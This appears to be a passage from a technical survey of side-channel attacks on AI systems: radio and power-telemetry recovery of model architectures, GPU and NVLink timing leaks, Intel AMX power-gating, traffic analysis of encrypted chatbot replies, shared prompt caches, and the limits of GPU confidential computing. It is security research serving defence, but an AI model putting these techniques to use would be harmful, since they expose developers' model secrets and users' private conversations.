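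That remedy works for software anyone can download. A frontier developer may write its own GPU programs, and an attacker without a copy would have nothing to train on. For this reason, Maia and colleagues suggested using unusual software as a defense. ModelSpy also performs poorly on layer types and settings missing from its training data.

There is little evidence that this works on large language models. Xiao and colleagues show one trace from Llama and one labeled ChatGPT, without saying which model produced the second. The repeated blocks are visible in the signals, but the team didn't report reconstructing either architecture. The repetition might help an attacker, who would have less variety to sort out when many blocks are nearly identical. ModelSpy scored better on BERT than on ResNet-101, which is consistent with this.

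### What an architecture is worth

An attacker who recovers only the architecture still needs data and computing power to train new weights. Researchers have most often tested using the architecture to fool the victim's model. The attacker builds a stand-in for that model, finds small changes to an image that make the stand-in misclassify it, and tries the altered image on the real model. This is more likely to work if the two models have similar architectures.

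Xiao and colleagues tried this on five image classifiers. The attack succeeded 54% of the time on average with stand-ins based on ModelSpy's reconstructions, compared with 31% for an approach that combined several common architectures. With 100 categories instead of 10, the success rates were 59% and 39%. Knowing the exact architecture would have added at most a few percentage points.

A rough guess at the architecture sometimes worked as well as ModelSpy's reconstruction. Against ResNet-101, a stand-in based on the much smaller ResNet-34 matched the reconstruction, with a success rate of 56%. In such cases, an attacker who knows the general family gains little from knowing every layer.

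Knowing the architecture could also help an attacker recover the weights, since the probe attacks on weights assume it is known. If a frontier developer keeps its design secret, the number and size of the layers might help a competitor estimate what the model costs to run. These are reasonable guesses, but Maia, Xiao and their colleagues experimented on small image classifiers and did not assess how valuable a language model's architecture would be. An attacker gains nothing by recovering the architecture of an open model, because its developer already publishes it.

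### From one graphics card to thousands of GPUs

ModelSpy's example attacker poses as a maintenance worker and walks down the corridor outside an AI company's office with a receiver in a backpack. This scenario is plausible in an office where engineers run models on their own workstations. Few outsiders could get within six meters of a rack in a guarded data center, so the realistic attackers there are technicians, visitors and the operator.

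Once inside, they would face signals from many GPUs at once. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a research system with four H100 GPUs per server and reports that a standard rack holds about 8 to 12 server enclosures. With one server per enclosure, a rack would hold 32 to 48 GPUs. NVIDIA's newer racks hold 72, and a row of eight racks, roughly five meters wide, holds 576. A receiver sensitive enough to pick up one GPU from six meters away could be in range of hundreds of others with similar clocks.

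Mixed signals make a model's architecture harder to recover. When Maia and colleagues ran unrelated work on the target GPU, accuracy fell below 50% when that work took up nearly half of the GPU's capacity. Signals from neighboring GPUs would mix in the air instead, which nobody in this line of work has tested. The same team did separate the signals of several GPUs in one workstation, provided the power cables were more than 7 millimeters apart, but its sensor was almost touching the cable, an advantage that a distant antenna lacks.

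A large model is also split across GPUs. If eight GPUs each compute an eighth of every layer, the signal from any one of them shows layers far smaller than the real ones, with extra pauses while the GPUs exchange results. An attacker would have to know how the developer had divided the model to learn much from the durations. Xiao and colleagues recognize part of this problem, suggest that several antennas might separate the GPUs' signals, and leave multi-GPU systems to future work.

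The hardware is different too. Consumer cards have separate memory chips spread around the GPU on the circuit board, while the HBM in a data center accelerator has much shorter connections. That might weaken the memory signal or shift it to other frequencies, but none of these experiments measured the effect. Metal racks should also block some of the radiation, but they have openings for air and cables, and Horvath and colleagues didn't test the metal shielding they recommend.

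The closest published measurement on data center hardware comes from research on monitoring AI developers rather than stealing from them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 GPU on a research rig. They recorded 17 open language models and 25 other kinds of work, five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the GPU updated the weights.

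So a data center GPU leaks the general type of its work through its power supply. Gargiulo and Kulp didn't try to recover an architecture or measure anything at a distance, and they tested a single GPU that nobody else was using. Their H200 was a plug-in card with its own power cable, but many data center GPUs sit directly on the server's circuit board, where there may be no such cable to clamp. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) cites earlier studies that used power signatures to identify workloads on high-performance computing systems, which are closer in scale to an AI cluster.

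A brief search found no published attempt to recover a model's architecture from radio or magnetic signals in a working data center. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* covers a whole facility, but it deals with an operator who smuggles data past monitored network cables, possibly with hidden hardware. Smuggling data out is easier than recovering an architecture, because the operator can choose a signal that is easy to pick up.

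## Power and temperature readings available to software

Processors and GPUs contain sensors that help them stay within their power and temperature limits. The chip also passes the readings, a form of telemetry, to software so that operators can spot faults and manage energy use. An attacker whose program can read them remotely gets a rough version of the signal that other attackers measure with a probe or an antenna.

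On NVIDIA GPUs, software can read power and temperature through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) or nvidia-smi, a command-line tool built on it. Intel processors have energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), with separate figures for the processor cores and the memory. AMD has equivalents for its own GPUs and processors.

These sensors are much slower than a probe. RAPL gives about 1,000 readings a second. NVML's power figure is a one-second average, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), so it blurs short events even when polled more often and is far too coarse to show a single weight. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) puts NVML's error at 5% for a steadily loaded H100, but warns that it can significantly under-report short computations.

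A slow sensor can still reveal a small secret that is used repeatedly. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that an earlier attack, PLATYPUS, recovered encryption keys through the RAPL energy counters, even though each reading covered many encryptions. Linux then restricted the counters to administrators.

### Who can read the sensors

Someone who only sends prompts to a chatbot can't read any of these sensors, while the operator can read all of them. Customers who share a machine can read some sensors but not others.

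For *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of thermal attacks, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) tested which readings an ordinary account could access on a workstation with a recent NVIDIA GPU. The account could not read RAPL, but it could read the processor's temperature and frequency, and the GPU's temperature, power and clock speed.

Cloud providers can use NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to divide one GPU into partitions for several customers, each with its own memory and cores. The power reading still covers the whole GPU. Fu and colleagues found that on an A100, a data center GPU, a program without administrator rights could get this reading from inside a container (an isolated software environment) that had access to only one partition. The reading therefore included power used by the other partitions.

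NVIDIA has advised turning telemetry off for MIG and confidential computing. That would block this route, but customers who use the readings for monitoring would lose them. The A100 result suggests that telemetry isn't turned off automatically. A developer with exclusive use of whole racks doesn't have to worry about other tenants, so its main concern is the operator, or anyone who breaks into the operator's monitoring system.

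### Architectures from processor power

*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used RAPL to recover the architectures of image networks running on an Intel Xeon processor. The attacker's program and the victim's model ran in separate Docker containers. Linux had already restricted access to RAPL, but programs inside Docker containers could still read it, as could some types of virtual machine on Amazon's cloud.

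At 1,000 readings a second, a short layer may leave only one or two points in the recording. The team trained a neural network on 50,000 recordings from 10,000 architectures to label each point with a type of layer. It then estimated each layer's size from the amount of computing the recording implied. For a convolution layer,

work = input channels × filter width² × number of filters × output height × output width × batch size

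By this stage the attacker knows or has estimated every term on the right-hand side except the number of filters, and can calculate that number from an estimate of the work.

The team tested 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data, using one recording at a time. The recovered sequences of layers needed about 0.25 corrections per 100 layers, compared with 14 for ModelSpy's radio measurements. The conditions were favorable because the test networks came from the same families as the training networks, and because the victim processed 64 to 256 images at once, which spread each layer over more readings. On a different Intel processor, accuracy on the sequence of layers fell from 99.75% to 59.8%. It rose to 97.6% after the team retrained the system with recordings of 100 architectures on the new processor.

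The researchers reported the container problem to Docker in July 2023, and Docker planned to release a fix that September. Restricting RAPL to administrators doesn't help when the administrator is the attacker. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes an attack that used RAPL to extract all of a model's parameters from an Intel SGX enclave, a type of TEE. That model also ran on a CPU. Other researchers have studied GPUs, where ordinary accounts can still read power data.

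### Transformers from GPU power

In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used readings from nvidia-smi to identify transformers. They first ran a small translation model on a GTX 1660 Ti laptop GPU. The GPU's power draw rose slightly while the model read the input, then climbed in steps as the model generated the translation word by word. Larger models drew more power and produced more steps.

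The main experiments used an A40, a data center GPU. For each model, the team made 100 two-minute recordings of power and temperature, taking seven readings a second. They trained a classifier on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identify the family of a public language model (four families) | 89% |
| Identify the family of a public vision model (four families) | 84.75% |
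| Tell apart two language models from Meta by number of layers | 100% |
| Tell apart four T5 language models by number of attention heads | 100% |

In these tests, the classifier chose from a fixed list of models and had been trained on other recordings of each one. It therefore recognized known models and did not reconstruct unfamiliar ones. Four of the eight language models belonged to the T5 family, so always answering "T5" would have scored 50% on the first task. A frontier developer's unpublished model would not be on the list, but an attacker might still learn which public model a company has adapted.

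Chaudhuri and colleagues also made the attack easier by starting each recording with the GPU at 28°C and letting it cool in between. They assumed an attacker in one virtual machine and a victim in another on the same GPU, but reported no test on a commercial cloud.

The team then used the leaked details to build stand-ins for two vision models, and crafted altered images that fooled the originals 93% of the time on average. It gave no success rate for stand-ins built without those details, so the benefit of the leak is unclear. ModelSpy made that comparison for its own reconstructions and found a clear benefit on average.

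### A user's age from a shared GPU

Fu and colleagues targeted the user's information rather than the model's. Some newer language models compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called a recurrent state. The model they tested, IBM's Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, has a recurrent state and also contains many small subnetworks called experts, using only six of them per layer for each token. The recurrent state influences which six the model picks, even when the new text is public.

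The team processed the victim's session together with 15 identical copies of a public one. The copies all used the same experts, for a total of 1,920 units of work (40 layers × 8 tokens × 6 experts). In a check with 32 victims' sessions, each session's expert selections added 209 to 465 more units. Over many repetitions, this extra work delayed the end of the job by about a second on average, which the attacker could see as a later drop in the GPU's power. Because the attacker used the power sensor to time this drop, the sensor's slowness mattered less.

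The attacker used these delays to estimate the ages of 60 fictional authors whose comments the model had read. The average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age in the training data. In a more realistic version, the attacker used a single ordinary account to send the requests and read the power, and the error was 9.6 years.

The attacker gained little, given how much help the setup provided. The attacker had permission to add text to the victim's stored session, which a real service would have little reason to grant, and needed more than five minutes per author in the first version. The researchers also kept other work out of the victim's partition. Even so, private information crossed a boundary that MIG customers might expect to block it.

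### Heat

A chip and its cooler warm slowly, which blurs rapid changes in power. In a simplified model, if power rises and falls *f* times a second and the chip takes about *τ* seconds to respond, the temperature swing shrinks to

1 / √[1 + (2π*fτ*)²]

of what it would be if the change were very slow. Suppose *τ* is 10 seconds and a slow change would move the temperature by 20°C. If power instead rises and falls once a second, the swing is only about 0.3°C. The temperature in nvidia-smi is a whole number of degrees, so a swing that small would usually be invisible.

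Temperature readings are better for tracking a chip's activity over the past minute than for separating one model layer from the next. In *Energon*, the GPU's temperature rose gradually throughout the two-minute recordings, and it rose faster for larger models. The classifier used temperature and power together, so its accuracy doesn't show how much temperature contributed.

Aaryan and Zhou tested temperature alone. Their program had to tell apart eight workloads, four on the processor and four on the GPU, from 25-second recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would score about 0.125, it scored 0.726 with temperature, 0.709 with GPU power, and 0.958 with all the readings together. The near tie between the first two is misleading because the temperature readings covered both chips, while GPU power is a poor indicator of work on the processor.

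The survey also covers ThermalScope, an attack that times the warnings a processor issues when its temperature crosses a threshold. Without reading the temperature itself, the attack identified neural network architectures with more than 90% accuracy.

Thermal covert channels, in which one program deliberately heats the chip in a pattern that another program reads as a message, give a sense of how little data heat can carry. ThermalScope achieved 0.1 bits per second, and *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) cites rates of up to 12.5. At the higher rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take about 20,000 years, but a 128-bit key would take about ten seconds.

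### Frequency scaling

Chips also adjust their clock frequency and voltage to stay within their limits. *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-way balance between power, temperature and frequency. When a chip reaches its limit on one of these, that one stays roughly constant and the other two vary with the workload.

In tests on two desktop GPUs, the readings varied with the arithmetic operation being run. NVIDIA's RTX 3060 stayed at 1.905 gigahertz, while its power and temperature changed with the operation. AMD's RX 6600 reached its 100-watt limit, so its frequency changed, from about 2.5 gigahertz for addition to 2.16 for integer division. The readings also depended on the numbers the GPUs were processing. But each test ran one operation in a long loop, whereas a real model constantly switches between operations.

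Ordinary programs can often read a processor's frequency when they can't read its power. Gao and colleagues repeated their attack using frequency instead of RAPL and recovered the sequence of layers with 99.04% accuracy. An attacker may not need to read the frequency directly, since programs run more slowly when it drops. Taneja and colleagues used such delays to let a web page read the contents of another site displayed inside it. Power gating, which switches off idle parts of a chip, can also cause timing differences.

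### What happens on a busy machine

In most of these experiments, the victim's model was the only demanding job running, and the researchers chose when it started. A shared cluster runs many jobs at once, and a whole-chip reading combines their effects.

Running other work on the same machine reduced accuracy by very different amounts across tests. A lightly used web server reduced DeepTheft's accuracy on the sequence of layers from 98.1% to 94.8%, but a heavy memory workload reduced it from 99.75% to 46.7%. When Aaryan and Zhou ran a second job on the GPU, their score for telling four image networks apart fell from 0.958 to 0.582, where guessing would give about 0.25. The 0.582 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.76. With one matrix-multiplication job in the background, Chaudhuri and colleagues still identified the family of a language model about 89% of the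 time. But their accuracy fell from 100% to 92% on the two Meta models and to 87% on the four T5 models.

The longer recordings in *Energon* may explain part of the difference, since short disturbances average out over two minutes. Its classifier also had an easier task than DeepTheft's, because it chose from a short list instead of finding every layer. In all three cases, the researchers picked the background work themselves. Real customers start and stop jobs unpredictably, and a service with many users mixes their requests in changing batches. The results are therefore only weak evidence that a tenant could use the sensors in a busy commercial cluster, though they are good evidence that the sensors leak information.

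### Power at the rack or the building

A meter on a rack or a building measures only total power use. The best accuracy figures for distinguishing training from inference come from individual GPUs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of NVIDIA GPU, using one set of readings per second. Those readings included memory use and data traffic as well as power, so a power meter would provide less information.

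Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy using only power measurements from a probe on one GPU's cable. Accuracy barely changed when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. That still left about 39,000 measurements a second, so the result doesn't show that a building's slower power meter would be enough.

Power readings also lose detail when they are taken farther from the chip. In *Bit2Watt* (2026), a study of GPU workloads designed to disturb power systems, a distinctive power pattern was clear in the GPU's own readings and progressively smoother in readings taken farther away. Coarse facility-level measurements were of limited use for detecting it.

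POLCA, a 2023 study of language models' power use across Microsoft's Azure cloud, provides the evidence closest in scale to a whole data center. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as finding systematic differences between training and inference. Its purpose was energy planning, so it supports the idea that the two differ in power use at scale, but it does not establish how reliably an outsider with one meter could tell them apart. The workload would be harder to identify at a site that does both at once than at one devoted to a single training run.

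## Timing measurements on shared hardware and network traffic

An attacker who can't read a power or temperature sensor can still time their own work. When two programs share a cache or a data link, the activity of one changes how long the other has to wait. Sometimes this happens through contention, when both programs need the resource at the same moment and one has to queue. The victim can also affect the attacker's timing after it has finished, by leaving data in a fast cache or leaving a circuit switched on, which makes the attacker's next operation run faster or slower.

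*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) measured contention on NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, using two programs on separate V100 GPUs. The receiving program measured delays of about 28,000 clock cycles when the link was quiet and about 68,000 when the sending program congested it. The sender used this difference to transmit a short text message. A victim doesn't cooperate like this, so an attacker has to work out what the delays mean.

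Someone who watches a machine's network connection without sharing its hardware can still infer what the machine was doing from the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets.

### Shared GPUs and the links between them

Early work on GPUs relied on performance counters, which tally events inside the chip so that developers can tune their programs. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane et al., 2018) showed that a spy program could use these counters to derive the "internal parameters" of a neural network that another program was running. These were features of the architecture, such as the number of neurons in a layer (UC Riverside, 2018), rather than weights.

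NVIDIA told the researchers that it would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. According to NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the restriction applies from driver version 419.17 on Windows and 418.43 on Linux. It is now the default, and administrators can lift it, as Kambli explains in *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Crusoe. In *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), Ubuntu rates the flaw medium severity and notes that an attacker needs local access to the machine.

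A program can still measure delays when the counters are blocked. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Leaky DNN, an attack on GPUs that run several users' programs in turns. The spy program measures delays as the GPU switches between programs, and these delays revealed the victim model's architecture, including its layer dimensions.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), by Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, showed that a program on one GPU can spy on a program running on another. One NVIDIA GPU can read another's memory over NVLink, so the spy can compete for cache space on the victim's GPU. The spy fills part of that cache with its own data, waits, and then measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read suggests that the victim has pushed the spy's data out of the cache. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Dutta's team used this method to infer information about a model on the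 remote GPU.

Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, monitored NVLink traffic instead of cache activity. They used a server with eight P100 GPUs and rented V100 machines in Google's cloud. Their spy program timed its own transfers over a shared link and, where possible, also read the NVLink counters. Some of those counters total the traffic of every program on the link, including those run by other users.

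With the counters alone, the team could identify which of 18 applications was running, some of them deep learning models, with an F1 score of up to 97.8%. The F1 score penalizes both missed detections and false alarms. In a harder test, the team tried to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The score was 91.6% using both delays and counters, and 86.9% using delays alone. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. NVIDIA's restriction on counters would therefore have lowered the spy's score by only about five points.

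Zhang and colleagues also found leakage between two virtual machines that exchanged no data. Each machine had two GPUs, and an unused physical link connected the two pairs. The counters on one of the spy's GPUs still tracked traffic between the victim's two GPUs closely enough to identify the characters with a score of 88.6%. This attack depended on the counters because isolation between the virtual machines prevented the spy from congesting the victim's link. But a customer who rents a virtual machine is its administrator, and the researchers say major cloud providers let customers install older drivers that don't restrict access to the counters.

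This is weaker evidence about commercial clouds than it first appears, because the team rented one four-GPU machine from Google and split it into two virtual machines itself. The test shows that the hardware leaks information across such a split, but not that Google would put two unrelated customers on GPUs connected this way.

The P100 and V100 are also several generations old. Zhang and colleagues left newer versions of NVLink to future work, along with the NVSwitch chips that now connect the GPUs in a rack.

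### A matrix unit that takes time to wake up

Recent Intel Xeon server processors contain a small accelerator called AMX (Advanced Matrix Extensions), which multiplies matrices. To save power, the chip switches off an idle AMX unit in stages, and switching it back on takes time. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found that a multiplication took about 50 clock cycles if the unit had just been in use, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses.

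An attacker whose program runs on the same processor core as the victim's model can time a multiplication. If it is fast, the model has just used AMX. Even this single yes-or-no result can reveal private information, because some models decide how much computing to do based on such information.

One example is a model that stops early when it is confident of its answer. Models tend to be more confident about examples they saw in training, so an early stop suggests that the input was in the training data. In a test on a 24-layer transformer that could stop after the twelfth layer, the attack correctly classified inputs as in or out of the training data 81% of the time. It identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. Such an attack might expose a patient whose records were used to train a medical model, or help an author show that a company had trained on their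 book.

The delays also revealed which of two expert subnetworks had processed an input. The attack always identified the correct expert when one had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer. It was right 82% of the time when they differed by four layers, and 46% when they differed by two, which is no better than guessing. The team patterned this test on Mixtral, a public language model, but Mixtral's experts are all the same size, so the result is weak evidence about models of that kind.

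These models were very small, and the one with two experts was trained on only 784 sentences. But the delay doesn't depend on model size, and it was still visible when AMX ran inside a protected Intel SGX enclave.

Kalyanapu and colleagues also combined the delay with Spectre, a family of attacks in which a processor working ahead on a guess accesses data it shouldn't. Their attack leaked one bit every 15 seconds over a busy network. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take about half an hour and a terabyte of weights nearly four million years. The attack also requires suitable vulnerable code on the server.

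The researchers began reporting the problem to Intel in May 2023, and Intel confirmed it. Lenovo released firmware in June 2024 that deals with the most serious variants. A complete fix probably needs new hardware, because keeping the unit permanently on uses more power and keeping it permanently off slows computation. The team didn't test GPUs or TPUs, which do most of the arithmetic for large models, but it suggests that any accelerator that powers down idle circuits could leak in a similar way.

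### Encrypted traffic from chatbots

A chatbot usually sends its answer while it is still writing, one or a few tokens at a time. TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, hides the text but not its length:

size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant

A Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government agency can record the sizes of a chatbot's messages and the time between them. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of successive tokens to reconstruct plausible versions of chatbots' replies. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each message.

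In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried to detect the topic of a conversation with a language model from the sizes and timing of network packets. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, then sent each version 100 times to 28 language models on commercial services, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each of the 28 models, they trained a classifier on the packet data and tested it on 20 versions of the question held out from training.

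The score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is 100% for a classifier that finds every conversation on the topic with no false alarms. The researchers collected all the data before the fixes.

| Service | Models tested | Best score for each model | Fix reported by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2 | 99.9–100% | September 2025 |
| xAI | 2 | 99.0–99.9% | August 2025 |
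| Alibaba | 2 | 99.0–99.1% | None |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 98.3–99.4% | None |
| Lambda | 2 | 97.7–97.8% | None |
| Groq | 2 | 97.6–99.7% | None |
| OpenAI | 4 | 97.1–98.9% | August 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 91.2% | None |
| Google | 3 | 81.9–84.0% | None |
| Microsoft Azure | 6 | 76.9–99.9% | October 2025 |
| Amazon | 2 | 71.2–77.5% | None |

Packet sizes alone were enough for most of the models. Google's lower scores may be partly due to batching, since two of its models sent about 55 tokens at a time. Batching can't be the whole explanation, because one of Amazon's models sent single tokens and scored only 77.5%, while Alibaba's sent about four at a time and scored 99%.

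McDonald and Bar Or then estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the topic. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20% of the relevant conversations with 100% precision, meaning no false alarms at all. Precision in this case is

precision = share found / (share found + 10,000 × false alarm rate)

The published figures are consistent with a test on about 2,340 unrelated conversations per model, a fifth of the total. With one false alarm in 2,340, an eavesdropper who finds half of the relevant conversations would have a precision of 10.5%, the figure given for four of the models. So "100%" appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in roughly 2,340 unrelated conversations, which is too few to show how it would perform on 10,000. The researchers advise a conservative reading. There is strong evidence that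 topics leak, but much weaker evidence that mass surveillance could be nearly error-free.

OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to each message, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar measures. When McDonald and Bar Or tested the padding on a model in Azure, the score fell from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft's company blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) calls what is left "no longer a practical risk". That is plausible when an eavesdropper is searching for a rare topic among many users. In the unpadded tests, a model with a similar score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the eavesdropper found a tenth of the relevant conversations. Microsoft's claim is less reassuring for someone already under suspicion, whose conversations an eavesdropper could watch for months. Some providers declined to make changes and others never replied. When the fixes became public, iTnews' *AI providers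 plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the conversation itself. They examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defenses in only one. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations and their traffic. The attacker then looks for recorded traffic that resembles the victim's and has a language model write text that fits both the corresponding conversations and the victim's packet sizes.

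On medical and legal applications built on models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the attack recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. An attempt counted as a success if the reconstruction was at least 50% similar in meaning to the original, so the result is closer to a paraphrase than a transcript. The attacker also knew which application the victim was using. Medical questionnaires tend to resemble one another, as do legal clauses, which probably made the text easier to guess than an ordinary conversation.

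The speed of a reply can reveal information about the prompt. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. Easily predicted text then arrives in larger bursts. Bruce Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study that used these bursts to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of speculative decoding. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy fell as low as 24% for one version, still well above the 2% expected from guessing.

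More recent work has widened the range of targets, but in tests on the researchers' own servers. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten small public models was answering. It could distinguish two models with the same architecture but different training, so it was recognizing the whole deployed system. Using only the traffic in replies, it sorted unfamiliar prompts into six categories, such as coding and summarization, with 67.4% accuracy. The team could also often tell what kind of task a group of AI agents was working on from the traffic of a single agent.

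### Shared prompt caches

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. Many services cache the intermediate results, so a later prompt with the same opening can skip that part of the work, and the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If customers share the cache, a quick first token can reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and timed the reply. They compared 250 of these reply times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

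The team detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's own organization. Single measurements were noisy. For the shared caches the team could time from its own computer, average precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

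The timing also indicated that OpenAI's model was a decoder-only transformer, which the company had not disclosed. A model can reuse its computation for the opening of a prompt only if its processing of each token does not depend on later tokens, as in a decoder-only transformer.

An attacker can use this method to confirm a guess about a prompt, but can't read an unknown prompt directly. Gu and colleagues tested it with random text sent from their own accounts and didn't recover any real customer's data. They notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations.

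Giving each customer a separate cache closes this leak but loses some of the savings from sharing, so researchers have looked for ways to share a cache while hiding the timing. One proposal adds random delays, typically 20 milliseconds long. In its simulation, a reply takes 5 milliseconds when the text is in the cache and 50 when it isn't. The attacker can't average out the noise by resending the same prompt, because the first attempt puts the text in the cache. But a slow reply also holds up concurrent requests, and the attacker can time those. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) calculates that two such requests, well placed, would be enough to distinguish the two cases almost perfectly despite the noise. *Mirage* (2026) proposes waiting until many requests start probing the same opening, then delaying all their replies to match a slow one and releasing them in random order.

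### Access needed and secrets exposed

| Setting | What the attacker needs | What researchers learned | Where they tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared GPUs and links | A program on the victim's GPU or on one linked to it | Layer sizes; which application was running | Their own or rented machines |
| Intel AMX | Usually a program on the same processor core | Whether an input was in the training data; which expert the model used | Their own server, with small models |
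| Reply traffic | A position on the network path | Topics and approximate text | Live services and their own servers |
| Shared prompt caches | An ordinary account | Whether someone had recently sent a particular text | Live services |

None of these measurements recovered a large model's weights. Multiplying two matrices normally takes the same time whatever numbers they contain, so an attacker can infer from a delay how much work the chip did, but little about the values. Hardware or software that skips zeros is an exception. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an attack that used the time saved by skipping zeros to predict a network's classifications, but knowing where some zeros are is far from enough to recover the weights.

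A frontier developer that uses whole racks doesn't share its hardware with strangers' programs, but if it serves the public, it can't stop eavesdroppers from observing its network traffic from outside the data center. Confidential computing doesn't prevent this, because the sizes and timing of packets are still visible when they leave the protected hardware.

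## How confidential computing on GPUs works and where its protection stops

The H100, from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. In this mode, it turns off the performance counters that one program can use to infer what another is doing, and it encrypts the data it exchanges with the host. The design does not hide the chip's power use or radio emissions from someone nearby.

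Most public information about the design comes from NVIDIA. The main independent evidence comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University, who reverse-engineered the system because NVIDIA has published few specifications. They released their results in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) and presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), at the machine learning conference MLSys.

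### What the chipmakers promise to stop

According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, a customer of confidential computing no longer has to trust the boot firmware, the host's operating system or the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines). Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV. Only the newest version of SEV, SEV-SNP, is meant to withstand a fully malicious hypervisor.

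NVIDIA's threat model builds on Intel's and AMD's. The table follows Gu, Valdez and colleagues' account of it, except for the row on interposers.

| What the attacker does | Covered? | Main defense |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over the host's operating system, hypervisor or boot firmware | Yes | Isolated, encrypted memory for each confidential virtual machine |
| Reads or alters traffic between the host and the GPU | Yes | Encryption and integrity checks |
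| Installs altered firmware on the GPU | Yes | Signature checks and attestation |
| Reassigns a GPU to read what the last customer left behind | Yes | Wiping the GPU's memory |
| Opens the GPU's package to probe the HBM | No | None |
| Puts an interposer between the host processor and its memory | No | Memory encryption, which is not enough |
| Shuts the machine down | No | None |

For model weights, the exclusion of HBM matters most. Intel and AMD processors encrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted and relies on a firewall to keep the host out. The threat model treats opening the package as highly impractical, since an attacker would have to get through several layers of dense wiring and would probably destroy the chip. That assumption seems safe for a technician on a maintenance visit, but less so for a state laboratory with plenty of GPUs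 to practice on. Encrypting the HBM wouldn't stop the probe attacks that recover weights, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them.

Host memory is easier to reach because it sits on separate modules. Its encryption also lacks freshness, a gap that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited with an interposer in *DDRop*.

The chipmakers' position on side channels is less clear. When researchers used a power side channel to extract parts of encryption keys from SEV virtual machines, AMD replied that the method exploited known vulnerabilities and depended on the RAPL energy counters, which a SEV-SNP system can be configured to block. Blocking the counters addresses attacks that read power use through software, but not those that measure it with a physical probe. Gu, Valdez and colleagues list electromagnetic leakage among the risks to GPU hardware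 but add that such attacks typically assume the attacker shares direct access to the GPU, although ModelSpy's attacker needed only an antenna.

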